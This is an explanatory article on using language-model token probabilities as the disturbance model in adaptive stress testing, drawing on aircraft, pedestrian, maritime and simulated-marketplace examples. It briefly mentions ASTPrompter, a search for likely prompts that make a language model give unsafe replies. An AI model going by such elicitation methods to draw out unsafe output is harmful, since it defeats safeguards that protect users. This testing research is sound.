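# Using a language model's token probabilities as the disturbance model in adaptive stress testing

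## What adaptive stress testing needs from a disturbance model

Adaptive stress testing (AST) finds how an automated system is most likely to fail. A tester runs the system in a simulation, and a search algorithm chooses the disturbances, which are uncertain factors such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the moves of other drivers. The algorithm looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Engineers first used the method on aircraft and later on cars and ships.

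"Most probable" is defined only relative to a probability distribution over disturbances, called the disturbance model. For aircraft or pedestrians, engineers can fit this model to measurements or write it down from experience. Software agents that deal with people in writing face different disturbances, such as a notice that a payment service is down, a complaint, or a changed order. Almost no frequency tables exist for such texts. Large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, are an obvious candidate for the disturbance model because they assign a probability to any piece of writing. Whether they are suitable depends on how AST uses that probability.

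### The objective and the reward

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, split a simulator into a system under test, whose failures the tester wants to find, and an environment. The two interact in discrete time steps, and the state s_t describes both of them at step t. A disturbance x_t is any random quantity that acts on the environment, including the behaviour of other people in it. The disturbance model p(x | s) gives the probability of each disturbance in the current state (or the probability density, where disturbances are continuous quantities such as acceleration). Disturbances at different steps are independent except for what the state carries forward. If E is the set of failure states and T the final step, the objective is

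$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E .$$

In words: among all the sequences of disturbances that end in failure, find the one with the largest product of probabilities.

To search for it, Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial which choices earn the highest total reward. They therefore turn the objective into a reward for each step:

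$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

R_E is a fixed bonus. The miss distance d measures how near the run came to failing, for instance how close two aircraft came, and lets the algorithm distinguish a near miss from a run in which nothing happened. The third line contains the probabilities. Since log a + log b = log(ab), the log-probabilities of a run add up to the logarithm of the product in the objective. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the run with the largest sum also has the largest product. This works only if every step counts equally. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which would make late disturbances look less improbable than they are, so Lee and colleagues switch the discounting off.

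The bonus for failure, R_E, must be large enough that a failing run scores higher than a more probable harmless one. Suppose one run fails with a log-probability of −40 and another ends harmlessly with a log-probability of −10 and a miss distance of 5. Their totals are R_E − 40 and −15, so the harmless run scores higher if R_E is below 25. Once the algorithm has found a failure, it spends the rest of the search making that failure more probable. The reward does not depend on how severe the failure is.

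Many simulators don't expose their internal state. For these, the search algorithm picks random seeds. The simulator uses each seed to draw a disturbance from p(x | s), then returns the likelihood of that draw, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. A disturbance model must therefore produce disturbances that suit the current state and assign a likelihood to each.

### The aircraft study

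Lee and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system and supplied it as compiled software, so they could not inspect its internals. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

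The probabilities came from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, a statistical model fitted to a large amount of radar data from across the US national airspace. It supplied the starting positions for the two-aircraft encounters and a realistic stream of pilot commands to change airspeed, climb rate and turn rate. The simulation drew each starting position once and held it fixed. Sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed the system's first advisory after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. The algorithm chose only how the pilots flew when they were not carrying out an advisory.

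The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends most of its trials on the promising branches. In 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, it found 18 near mid-air collisions. It found 25 in 100 three-aircraft encounters, but these started from an artificial arrangement, with the aircraft on a circle and all heading for its centre. Plain random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

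In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the first advisory but before the pilots reacted to it, so one aircraft began its climb from below the other. Some three-aircraft failures came from conflicting coordination messages that left all the aircraft flying level, a problem the development team already knew about. The results went to that team and contributed to the certification case for ACAS X.

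The altitude-crossing run had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which Lee and colleagues describe as an "unnormalized" measure of likelihood. It is not a probability, because its value depends on the units used, such as feet or metres. They use these densities to compare failures. When they tested the older system, TCAS, against ACAS X, they called failures with densities around 10⁻⁹ more likely, according to the model, than failures at 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁴.

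Even this model, which was built from a national archive of radar tracks, got some behaviour wrong. In one group of failures, a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged these cases to be even rarer than the model predicted, because real pilots receive traffic alerts well before the first advisory. The simulation left out these alerts, so the model's frequencies were right for pilots in general but not for pilots who have just been warned.

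### Why likelihood matters, and what has replaced it

In many domains a search can almost always reach a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. No driving system can avoid that collision, so the designer learns nothing from finding it. The probability term ranks such unlikely failures lower. Without a good probability term, the search returns whichever failures are easiest to cause.

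*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) lists accurate models of all actors among the method's requirements and recommends a step reward proportional to the log-probability of the disturbance. Practice has not always followed this recommendation. Two of the paper's three worked examples, an aircraft system and a cart that balances a pole, use log-probabilities, but the third, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, uses a distance instead.

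That example comes from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019). They model the pedestrian with a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on holding course, and set its spreads by hand at 0.01 for sideways acceleration, 0.1 for acceleration along the path and 0.1 for sensor noise. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour would depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. As a proxy for probability, they use the Mahalanobis distance M, which measures how many standard deviations an action lies from the average one, generalised to several variables. The step reward is −log(1 + M). In a follow-up, *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), Koren and Kochenderfer use −M.

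Both proxies rank single actions correctly, because a Gaussian's density falls steadily as M grows, but they can misrank runs of several steps. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus M²/2, so the true penalty for a run, ignoring constants, is half the sum of the squared M values. Suppose one run has two moderately odd actions, with M = 2 for each, and another has one very odd action and one ordinary one, with M = 3 and M = 0. The true penalties are 4 and 4.5, so the first run is about 1.6 times as likely. The penalties are 4 and 3 under −M, and 2.2 and 1.4 under −log(1 + M), so a search using either proxy would rank the second run above the first, even though it is less likely.

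The most recent example, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026), departs further. In it, an algorithm steers two ships to cause a collision with a third, which carries the collision-avoidance system under test. The paper states the usual AST objective, including the product of probabilities, but its step reward has two other parts. One scores how smoothly a ship changes course, using an assumed bell curve centred on "no change" and rescaled to run from 0 to −1. The other rewards a ship for heading towards an interception. The trained algorithm produced collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on, which is useful to whoever has to repair the avoidance system. But the total reward is no longer a log-probability, and the interception term rewards behaviour that ordinary traffic would rarely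 show.

Adaptive stress testing has already used the Mahalanobis distance as a stand-in for likelihood. If a language model's score takes that role, a tester can likewise check whether it ranks whole runs in the same order as their likelihood would.

### The probability of a text

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some context c, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text w of n tokens follows from the chain rule of probability:

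$$P(w \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

A text's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats, and it equals the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6 nats.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For the four-token text, it is exp(4.6 / 4), or about 3.2. A lower value means that the text is more predictable to the model. Because perplexity uses an average, it doesn't account for length. An eight-token text with the same perplexity has probability 0.0001, one hundredth that of the four-token text. *ASTPrompter* (2024), an AST-style search for likely prompts that draw unsafe replies from a language model, uses perplexity as its measure of likelihood.

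Like the AST objective, the chain rule gives a product of conditional probabilities. If the context describes the current state and the text is a written disturbance, the tester can sum the log-probabilities of the tokens in each text, then sum over the steps of the run, and use the total in the reward above without changing the algorithm. But a bonus that suits a physical simulation may be far too small for written disturbances, because at a perplexity of 10, a disturbance of 100 tokens lowers the total by about 230 nats. Text is easier to handle than acceleration in that its values are true probabilities, which don't depend on the choice of units and sum to 1 over all finished texts. However, the tester needs the probabilities of events rather than of the texts that describe them.

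A base language model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of existing text. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on instructions, human preferences or other rewards. Both models output next-token probabilities, but post-training aims for good answers, which don't require the probabilities to stay close to how often people write something.

### A marketplace as the running example

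*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulated marketplace, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents act for businesses. The agents can search, send messages, propose orders, pay and fetch new messages. A buying agent does not know at first who can fill a request or at what price, and a selling agent does not know the customer's budget. The experiments used synthetic data on contractors and Mexican restaurants.

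In the running example, the buying agents together are the system under test, and the sellers, payment service and customers are the environment. Each round introduces one written disturbance. It may be a scenario, such as "the payment service rejects all cards for the next hour", or a message from a customer persona, such as a retired teacher who writes curtly and often changes their mind. A failure occurs when an agent spends more than its customer authorised. The miss distance is the smallest amount any customer had left before reaching their spending limit.

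Two conditions from the aircraft application also apply here. First, disturbances must be independent given the state. A customer's third message depends on the first two, so the state has to include the correspondence so far. Second, as Koren and Kochenderfer point out, the search must control all the randomness in the simulation so that the same disturbances always lead to the same result. Buying agents that run on language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester has to fix their random seeds or treat their choices as further disturbances. Otherwise, a run's score doesn't account for how the agents' own random choices contributed to the failure.

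An ordinary disturbance may be enough to make an agent fail. Bansal and colleagues found that all the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a good one. An agent could therefore overpay because the best seller replied slightly late. A customer who sends forged bank instructions could also cause an agent to overpay, but a designer would want to hear about the delay first because it is more likely.

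### Three uses and their demands

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that the system fails. The first needs no probabilities, the second needs a ranking by likelihood, and the third needs actual probability values. Weighing how likely a failure is against how bad it is falls between the second and third in the probability information it needs. The survey treats this weighing as part of designing the search's cost function.

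Invented figures show how the demands differ. Suppose that two disturbances always make an agent overspend, and that two faulty models score them.

| Disturbance | Overspend (dollars) | True probability per round | Model A: probabilities ten times too small | Model B: log-probabilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service fails, agent pays twice | 40 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
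| Customer revises a paid order, agent buys both versions | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

**Ranking failures** requires only the correct order, and both models get it right. For runs of several rounds, the condition is a little stricter, as the pedestrian example showed. Multiplying every log-probability by the same positive number preserves the order of runs. Adding the same constant to each round's log-probability preserves it only if the runs have equal length, since otherwise the constant favours longer or shorter runs, depending on its sign.

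**Trading likelihood against severity** requires correct ratios between probabilities. The true expected losses per round are 0.40 dollars for the payment failure and 2 dollars for the revised order, so the revised order deserves attention first. Model A makes both figures ten times smaller, which keeps that ranking. Model B gives 0.004 and 0.002 dollars, which reverses it. One of the cost functions that Corso and colleagues describe subtracts λp(x) from a measure of safety, where the user chooses the weight λ. Choosing λ by intuition can hide an error in the ratios, but λ then no longer measures how the tester trades loss against probability. When whole runs are as improbable as those in the aircraft study, λp(x) is also negligible next to the safety term unless λ is enormous, so logarithms are more practical.

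**Estimating risk** requires correct absolute values of p(x), because the probability of failure is the sum of p(x) over every run that fails. In the table, the true probability is 1.1% per round, but Model A gives 0.11% and Model B about 0.01%. Importance sampling, which draws failures more often than they occur and then reweights them, has the same problem because the weights contain p(x).

Finding the most likely failure doesn't determine the total probability of failure either. Koren and colleagues note that its likelihood bounds that of every other failure, but the bound applies only to each failure individually. A thousand failures, each half as likely as the most likely one, are together 500 times as likely as that one. AST-style searches also tend to converge on a single failure, which *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance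 Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives as a reason for estimating the whole distribution.

The aviation engineers could make such estimates because their disturbance model was based on counts of real flights. In almost six million simulated encounters drawn from the radar-based model, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS, according to official figures that Lee and colleagues reproduce. If the model had made every dangerous encounter ten times too rare, the estimated risk would still have been about a fifth lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. But a regulator with a fixed limit on collision risk would have approved or refused ACAS X based on an estimate that was ten times too low.

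## Deciding what the language model's probability refers to

The radar-based model in the aircraft study estimated how often pilots fly in certain ways, whereas a language model estimates how likely one piece of text is to follow another. A tester has to decide what that probability means for the deployed system, and the answer can differ between disturbances in the same simulation. In the marketplace, a seller's message may come from an AI agent, a complaint comes from a person, and a payment outage is an event that someone has to describe in text before the model can assign it a probability.

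### Agent messages, human messages and events

Suppose that the sellers' agents run on a language model and that the tester uses that model as the disturbance model. In deployment, a selling agent produces the message "We can hold this price for ten minutes" by drawing tokens from the model's distribution. The model's probability for that message is therefore the true probability of the disturbance, provided that the tester uses the same model version, sampling settings and prompt, including the business's instructions and the correspondence so far. If a business tells its agent to press for quick decisions and the tester leaves that instruction out, the tester calculates the message's probability under a different prompt from the one the deployed agent receives.

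The model cannot tell the tester how common each kind of seller is. If a share π_k of sellers uses the combination k of model and instructions, the probability that a randomly chosen seller opens with message x in state s is

$$p(x\mid s)=\sum_k \pi_k\,P_k(x\mid s).$$

Suppose the message has a probability of 1 in a million under the instructions that 70% of sellers use, and 1 in 10,000 under the instructions that the other 30% use. Its overall probability is about 31 in a million, nearly all of it from the 30% group. The share of sellers using each set of instructions has to come from market records.

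When the model generates a customer's message, it stands in for a human writer. Developers train a base model to match the distribution of its training text, so its probability for a complaint estimates how often people write that complaint in a similar context. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the training text resembles what customers write, and private messages to a shopping agent probably make up little of that text. Wagner and Abend (2025) add in *Express Your Doubts* that raw text is a skewed sample of what people think because it over-represents dominant perspectives. A survey can correct for this by choosing and weighting its respondents, but web text has no such correction. The model's probability is still the right kind of quantity, since the tester wants the frequency of a text.

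For events, the probability of the text is not the probability of what it describes. The tester, not anyone in the marketplace, writes "the payment service rejects all cards for the next hour" to tell the simulator what happens. The tester wants to know how often payment services fail in that way. The probability of the sentence would equal the probability of the outage only if people wrote about outages exactly as often as they occur, and always in those words.

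Wagner and Abend argue against reading token probabilities as event probabilities, but they work out when the two coincide. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If the context establishes that a witness saw the toss and always reports the result truthfully, an ideal language model gives "heads" a probability of 0.6. The probabilities no longer match if the witness mentions only interesting results, or if the writer has not seen the toss and has to guess. The best guess is always "heads", so an ideal model gives it a probability of 1. They call this a response distribution, meaning the probability that someone gives an answer rather than the probability that the answer is true.

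### How text misstates frequencies

Unlike the faithful witness, most writers write about the unusual and leave out what their readers take for granted, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed this with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, compared with 725,000 for "breathed", and "was late" appeared 369,000 times, compared with 24,000 for "was on time". For crashes, they also compared the counts with US figures for 2006. The last column of the table here divides mentions by crashes.

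| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The ratios are rough because the web text also covers other countries and years. But a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, and differences in country and year are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

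Write r(e) for the average number of mentions per occurrence of an event e. A model that had learned the text frequencies perfectly would then give

$$\log P_{\text{text}}(e)=\log P(e)+\log r(e)+\text{constant}.$$

The value of log r(e) differs by 9.8 nats between plane and car crashes, and in adaptive stress testing this error would enter the reward directly. The two faulty models in the previous section distorted every probability by the same rule, so they preserved the ranking of single disturbances. Reporting bias can change the ranking because its error differs from event to event. For example, there were more than 1,000 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash, but plane crashes are mentioned more than twice as often.

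Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to writers telling readers no more than they need, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, and choosing subjects that interest people. Writers omit even unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's arm. In the marketplace, the slightly late reply that leads an agent to overpay is both common and trivial, so hardly anyone writes about such delays. Forged bank instructions are rarer but make a better story. A search that treats text probabilities as event probabilities will therefore favour forgeries over late replies.

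Language models might correct some of this by generalising from their training text, but they can also make it worse. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) used US statistics to estimate how often various things happen to a person in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered, and compared these frequencies with the scores that three models gave to the same verbs in sentences such as "The person is ...". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 2.94 for raw phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than the raw counts for some everyday actions, such as eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did.

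Those models are tiny by present standards, and the evidence on larger ones is mixed. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Text is misleading about these colours because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They concluded that very large models, such as PaLM and GPT-3, overcome some forms of reporting bias. But in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine images with text. People who write captions tend to leave out counts and spatial relations, and more data, larger models and more languages did not make up for the omission. Training on captions from annotators told to include such details did help. The frequency of payment outages seems more like the missing counts than the colour of a banana, because a model can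 infer a fixed property from many kinds of sentence but has few sentences from which to infer a rate.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. The models' judgements of popularity followed how often something appeared in that text more closely than they followed its popularity on Wikipedia, and the effect was strongest in the larger models.

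Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries. The count ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a 224-fold gap, or 5.4 nats. Nemkova also asked two models from 2024 whether conflict in a country would escalate, meaning that deaths over a 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed the five escalations that occurred there.

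These results come from the models' answers to questions rather than their token probabilities, but a disturbance model could fail in the same way by responding to a country's or a payment provider's reputation instead of its current state. Adding recent event counts to the prompt lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations caught, from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. A simple regression on eleven features of recent violence, with no country names, scored 0.402. If a tester has even a short record of real outages, a small statistical model like this may be a better source of event probabilities.

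### What tests on sentence pairs establish

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence in favour of log-probabilities. Semantic plausibility is the degree to which a described event fits what people know about the world. The paper uses roughly 2,000 sentence pairs, each made up of a plausible sentence and a slightly altered, less plausible one. In the hardest set, two people swap roles, so "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny". In another set, a person and a thing swap roles, which produces impossible events such as "The laptop bought the teacher". In the third, only the object changes, so that an actor wins a battle instead of an award.

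They tested 7-billion-parameter models from three families, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. A model got a pair right if it assigned the plausible sentence a higher log-probability, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. For the human figures, they averaged people's ratings of each sentence on a seven-point scale.

| Pairs | Mistral, base / tuned | Falcon, base / tuned | MPT, base / tuned | People |
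|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people swap roles | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Person and thing swap roles | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Object changes | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.99 |

An earlier study, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), suggests that impossible events are easy to spot because they are almost absent from training text, so models correctly give them low probabilities. Likely and unlikely events are harder to tell apart because of reporting bias. Since a tester simulates only possible events, the relevant accuracies are in the first and third rows, which range from 0.71 to 0.93.

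Kauf and colleagues also asked the models about plausibility in words, using four different prompts. The best prompt asked which of two sentences was more plausible. With it, the tuned Mistral model scored 0.84 on the hardest set, slightly above the base model's 0.82 with log-probabilities. Another prompt left the same tuned model at 0.50, and Falcon and MPT did no better than chance with any of the four. Log-probabilities were thus more dependable, though not always more accurate. Wagner and Abend nevertheless recommend asking models to state event probabilities. This conflicts less with Kauf and colleagues' results than it seems to, because those results show what small models could do with simple prompts, while Wagner and Abend argue that stated probabilities are the right target for better models and concede that current ones often state them badly.

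Grammatical voice also affected the results. The hardest set contains each pair in both the active and the passive voice ("The boy was tutored by the nanny"). The events are the same, so a good disturbance model would rank each pair the same way in either voice. Yet much of the drop in accuracy from the base models to their instruction-tuned versions came from the active sentences. A tester who scores scenarios with a post-trained model could therefore get a different ranking just by rephrasing them.

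Comparing near-identical sentences cancels out most irrelevant influences on log-probability. Both sentences in a pair have about the same length and nearly the same words, so the difference in their log-probabilities mostly reflects the event. These influences don't cancel when the comparison is between a payment outage and a customer who revises a paid order, because the descriptions differ in length, vocabulary, and how often people write about such events. Accuracy on pairs also depends only on which sentence scores higher. If a model doubled all its log-probabilities, as the faulty Model B did, every accuracy in the table would stay the same, although the ratios between probabilities would be badly wrong. The accuracies were also measured against people's sense of plausibility, which the news may influence. The results therefore support using log-probabilities to choose between two close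 variants of one scenario, but not to claim, for example, that an outage is ten times as likely as a revised order.

Adaptive stress testing also needs probabilities that respond correctly to the current state. A second experiment by Kauf and colleagues tested how language models respond to context. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd on its own or after a remark that Anna was a cute child, but it makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". The models gave the key word, here "beak", a higher probability after the relevant sentence than after the irrelevant one in 90% to 99% of the items. For the whole sentence, the figure was only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, a model adjusts quickly, and it may even give the yellow tail a higher probability in the context where the beak made no sense. The total probability of a long disturbance can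 therefore fail to show that one word did not fit the state.

Later work has found a more serious weakness. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested 35 base models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of sentences in which word associations conflict with possibility. For example, an explorer could conceivably give a car a parking ticket and a brake could not, but the word "brake" is more closely associated with "car". On such pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. Larger size did not help in the Pythia family, where accuracy never rose above chance from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The pairs cover only one kind of impossibility, in which a thing does what only a living being can do, but word association could also affect the probabilities of possible events. A marketplace scenario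 full of words such as "invoice" and "refund" may receive a higher probability than a more likely one in which a customer's toddler gets hold of the phone.

A language model's internal activations may distinguish categories such as probable and impossible events better than its output probabilities do. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of sentences from different categories and averaged the differences between the model's activations for them. The average gave a direction in activation space, and they classified new pairs by comparing how far each sentence lay along it. In models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability on average for every pair of categories they could compare. A tester could use a sentence's position along the direction to screen out nonsense, but not as log p(x | s) in the reward, because the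 position is not a probability.

For longer descriptions and stronger models, the evidence comes from prompting. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences with an agent, an action, an object, an instrument and a place, and varies only the agent. In one example, the person catching a football with their hands on the pitch is, from most to least plausible, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the best model put only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" sentences in the right category, and people also disagreed most near that boundary. Many useful disturbances fall in this middle range because they are unusual enough to disrupt the agent under test but ordinary enough to happen.

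### The generating prompt and the scoring context

The simplest way to obtain scenarios is to ask a model for them, for instance with the prompt "Describe something that would make a shopping agent overspend". As the model writes its answer, it computes the probability of that text given a request for failures. Nobody makes such a request in operation, so this probability does not measure how likely the disturbance is to occur there.

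Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong, even on the generous assumption that the request does no more than restrict the model to scenarios that end in failure. Let s be the state of the marketplace, x a scenario and F the event that the agent overspends. Then

$$P(x\mid F,s)=\frac{P(F\mid x,s)\,P(x\mid s)}{P(F\mid s)}.$$

The tester needs P(x | s), but the request yields P(x | F, s). This also depends on P(F | x, s), the model's implicit estimate of what makes shopping agents overspend. The tester runs the simulation to observe this directly instead of relying on the estimate.

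This example adds a third disturbance to the two in the previous section, whose figures were invented. The new one is a late reply from the best seller, which happens in one round in 20. In the simulation, each of the three always makes the agent overspend. But the model has no information about this agent's tendency to accept first offers, and it gives a late reply only a 0.01 probability of causing a failure. If at most one disturbance occurs per round and nothing else causes a failure, the model's P(F | s) is 0.0005 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0115.

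| Disturbance | P(x given s) | Model's P(F given x, s) | P(x given F, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller replies late | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.043 |
| Payment service fails | 0.01 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Customer revises a paid order | 0.001 | 1 | 0.087 |

The late reply is the most likely failure, five times as likely as the payment failure. When the prompt includes the request, the model ranks the late reply last and makes it look 20 times less likely than the payment failure. Adaptive stress testing would then miss the weakness that nobody had anticipated. The model keeps the other two disturbances in the correct order but gives them probabilities 87 times too high, an error of about 4.5 nats each. That factor is 1/P(F | s), which changes with the state, so it can also distort comparisons between runs that pass through different states.

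Real requests depart even further from P(x | s), because they elicit what Wagner and Abend call a response distribution. In their example, when a model simply continues the text "The keys to the cabinet", the probability it gives the next word "are" should be close to that word's frequency in such sentences. If a prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow, and "are" is the most frequent, its probability should be close to 1. Similarly, the probability of an answer to "describe a failure" reflects how good the answer is, and dividing it by a known factor won't turn it into a frequency.

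Separating generation from scoring solves this. The tester can put anything in the generating prompt, since it is used only to produce candidate scenarios. The tester then discards that prompt and computes the log-probability of the finished scenario after a scoring context, which contains only what would be present in operation. For an outage, this could be an operations log that lists the time, the open orders and the latest messages, with the scenario as its next entry. The context should not mention a test, a failure or anything unusual, except for trouble already caused by an earlier disturbance in the same run, which the log should include because it is part of the state.

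A neutral context can contain text. For a selling agent's message, it is the exact deployment prompt, including any instruction to press the buyer. For a customer's message, it is the correspondence so far. For an event, it should be a kind of document that records both routine and unusual events. Gordon and Van Durme note that reporting bias varies by genre, so a log is a better choice than a news report. Some bias will remain, because people probably post logs online mostly when something has gone wrong. A tester can roughly estimate this bias by comparing the scores of a routine entry and a failure entry in the same context. If the payment service fails in one round in 100, "card payments working normally" should score about 4.6 nats above "card payments failing". A much smaller gap, or a negative one, would suggest that the context still makes failures too likely.

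## Assigning probabilities to personas

Suppose a customer misses a confirmation and orders the same lamp again, and the buying agent pays for both. The probability of this failure depends on how many customers tend to miss confirmations and how often those customers do so. A language model can write both the persona and the second order, and it assigns a probability to each text. Adding the two log-probabilities is not a reliable way to estimate how likely the failure is, because the probability of a persona's description is a poor measure of how common that kind of person is.

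### Two factors

Let π_k be the share of customers who belong to type k, and let P(x | k, s) be the probability that a customer of that type sends message x in state s. The probability that a customer is of type k and sends x is then

$$p(k,x\mid s)=\pi_k\,P(x\mid k,s).$$

Summing over the types gives p(x | s), just as it did for sellers with different instructions. In a conversation of several messages, the customer remains the same person, so the share enters the log-probability only once:

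$$\log \pi_k+\sum_t \log P(x_t\mid k,s_t).$$

For a type that makes up 2% of customers, log π_k is −3.9 nats. A tester who added it at each of ten messages would subtract 39 nats from the conversation's log-probability and overlook every failure that a rare customer causes in a long conversation.

The share also depends on how finely the tester divides the customers. If retired people are 20% of customers and the tester splits them into 20 equal groups by former occupation, each group scores 3 nats lower than the undivided group did, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The tester should therefore fix the list of types before the search starts. If it doesn't matter who sends the message, summing over types avoids the problem.

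### What the probability of a description measures

Suppose that a description d makes clear both the type k and the set of attributes A that the writer chose to mention. The chain rule then splits its probability into three parts:

$$P(d)=P_{\text{text}}(k)\;P(A\mid k)\;P(d\mid A,k).$$

Only the first part resembles π_k, and it carries reporting bias because it reflects how often people write about the type. The second part falls with every attribute the writer adds, even one that has no bearing on how the customer shops. For example, "a retired teacher with a dog" can't be more probable than "a retired teacher" followed by any text. The third part is the choice of words. With invented figures, the three parts might be 1 in 50, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which gives a total log probability of −20 nats. A clumsier phrasing with a probability of 1 in a million would lower the total to −24.6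 nats, a drop larger than the 3.9 nats for the type's share.

A persona description can also include the behaviour whose probability the second factor should measure. If the persona is "a man who always orders everything twice", a repeated order is almost certain given the persona, so π_k alone has to account for its rarity, but no census counts such men. A search that can write its own personas will quickly find ones like this, so the tester should define types by attributes that somebody has counted, such as age or past number of orders.

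Fixed answer options remove the effects of wording and of the number of attributes. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* to test language models on US population statistics from ten sources, including the census bureau's yearly survey and labour statistics. They asked, for example, whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana, and compared the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" with the survey's figures. For models whose token probabilities weren't available, they repeated the question and counted the answers. The models did poorly overall, so even the answer to a fixed-option question about a single attribute is weak evidence of how common a type of person is.

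### Who the models generate

Audits of generated people suggest that asking a model for a thousand customers and counting each type wouldn't give accurate probabilities either. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared official labour statistics with more than 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. On average, the profiles underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

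Most of the models assigned one gender per occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender. The gender a model favored wasn't always the real majority. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the statistics. The errors therefore include both exaggerated stereotypes and overcorrection, and a tester can't predict their direction.

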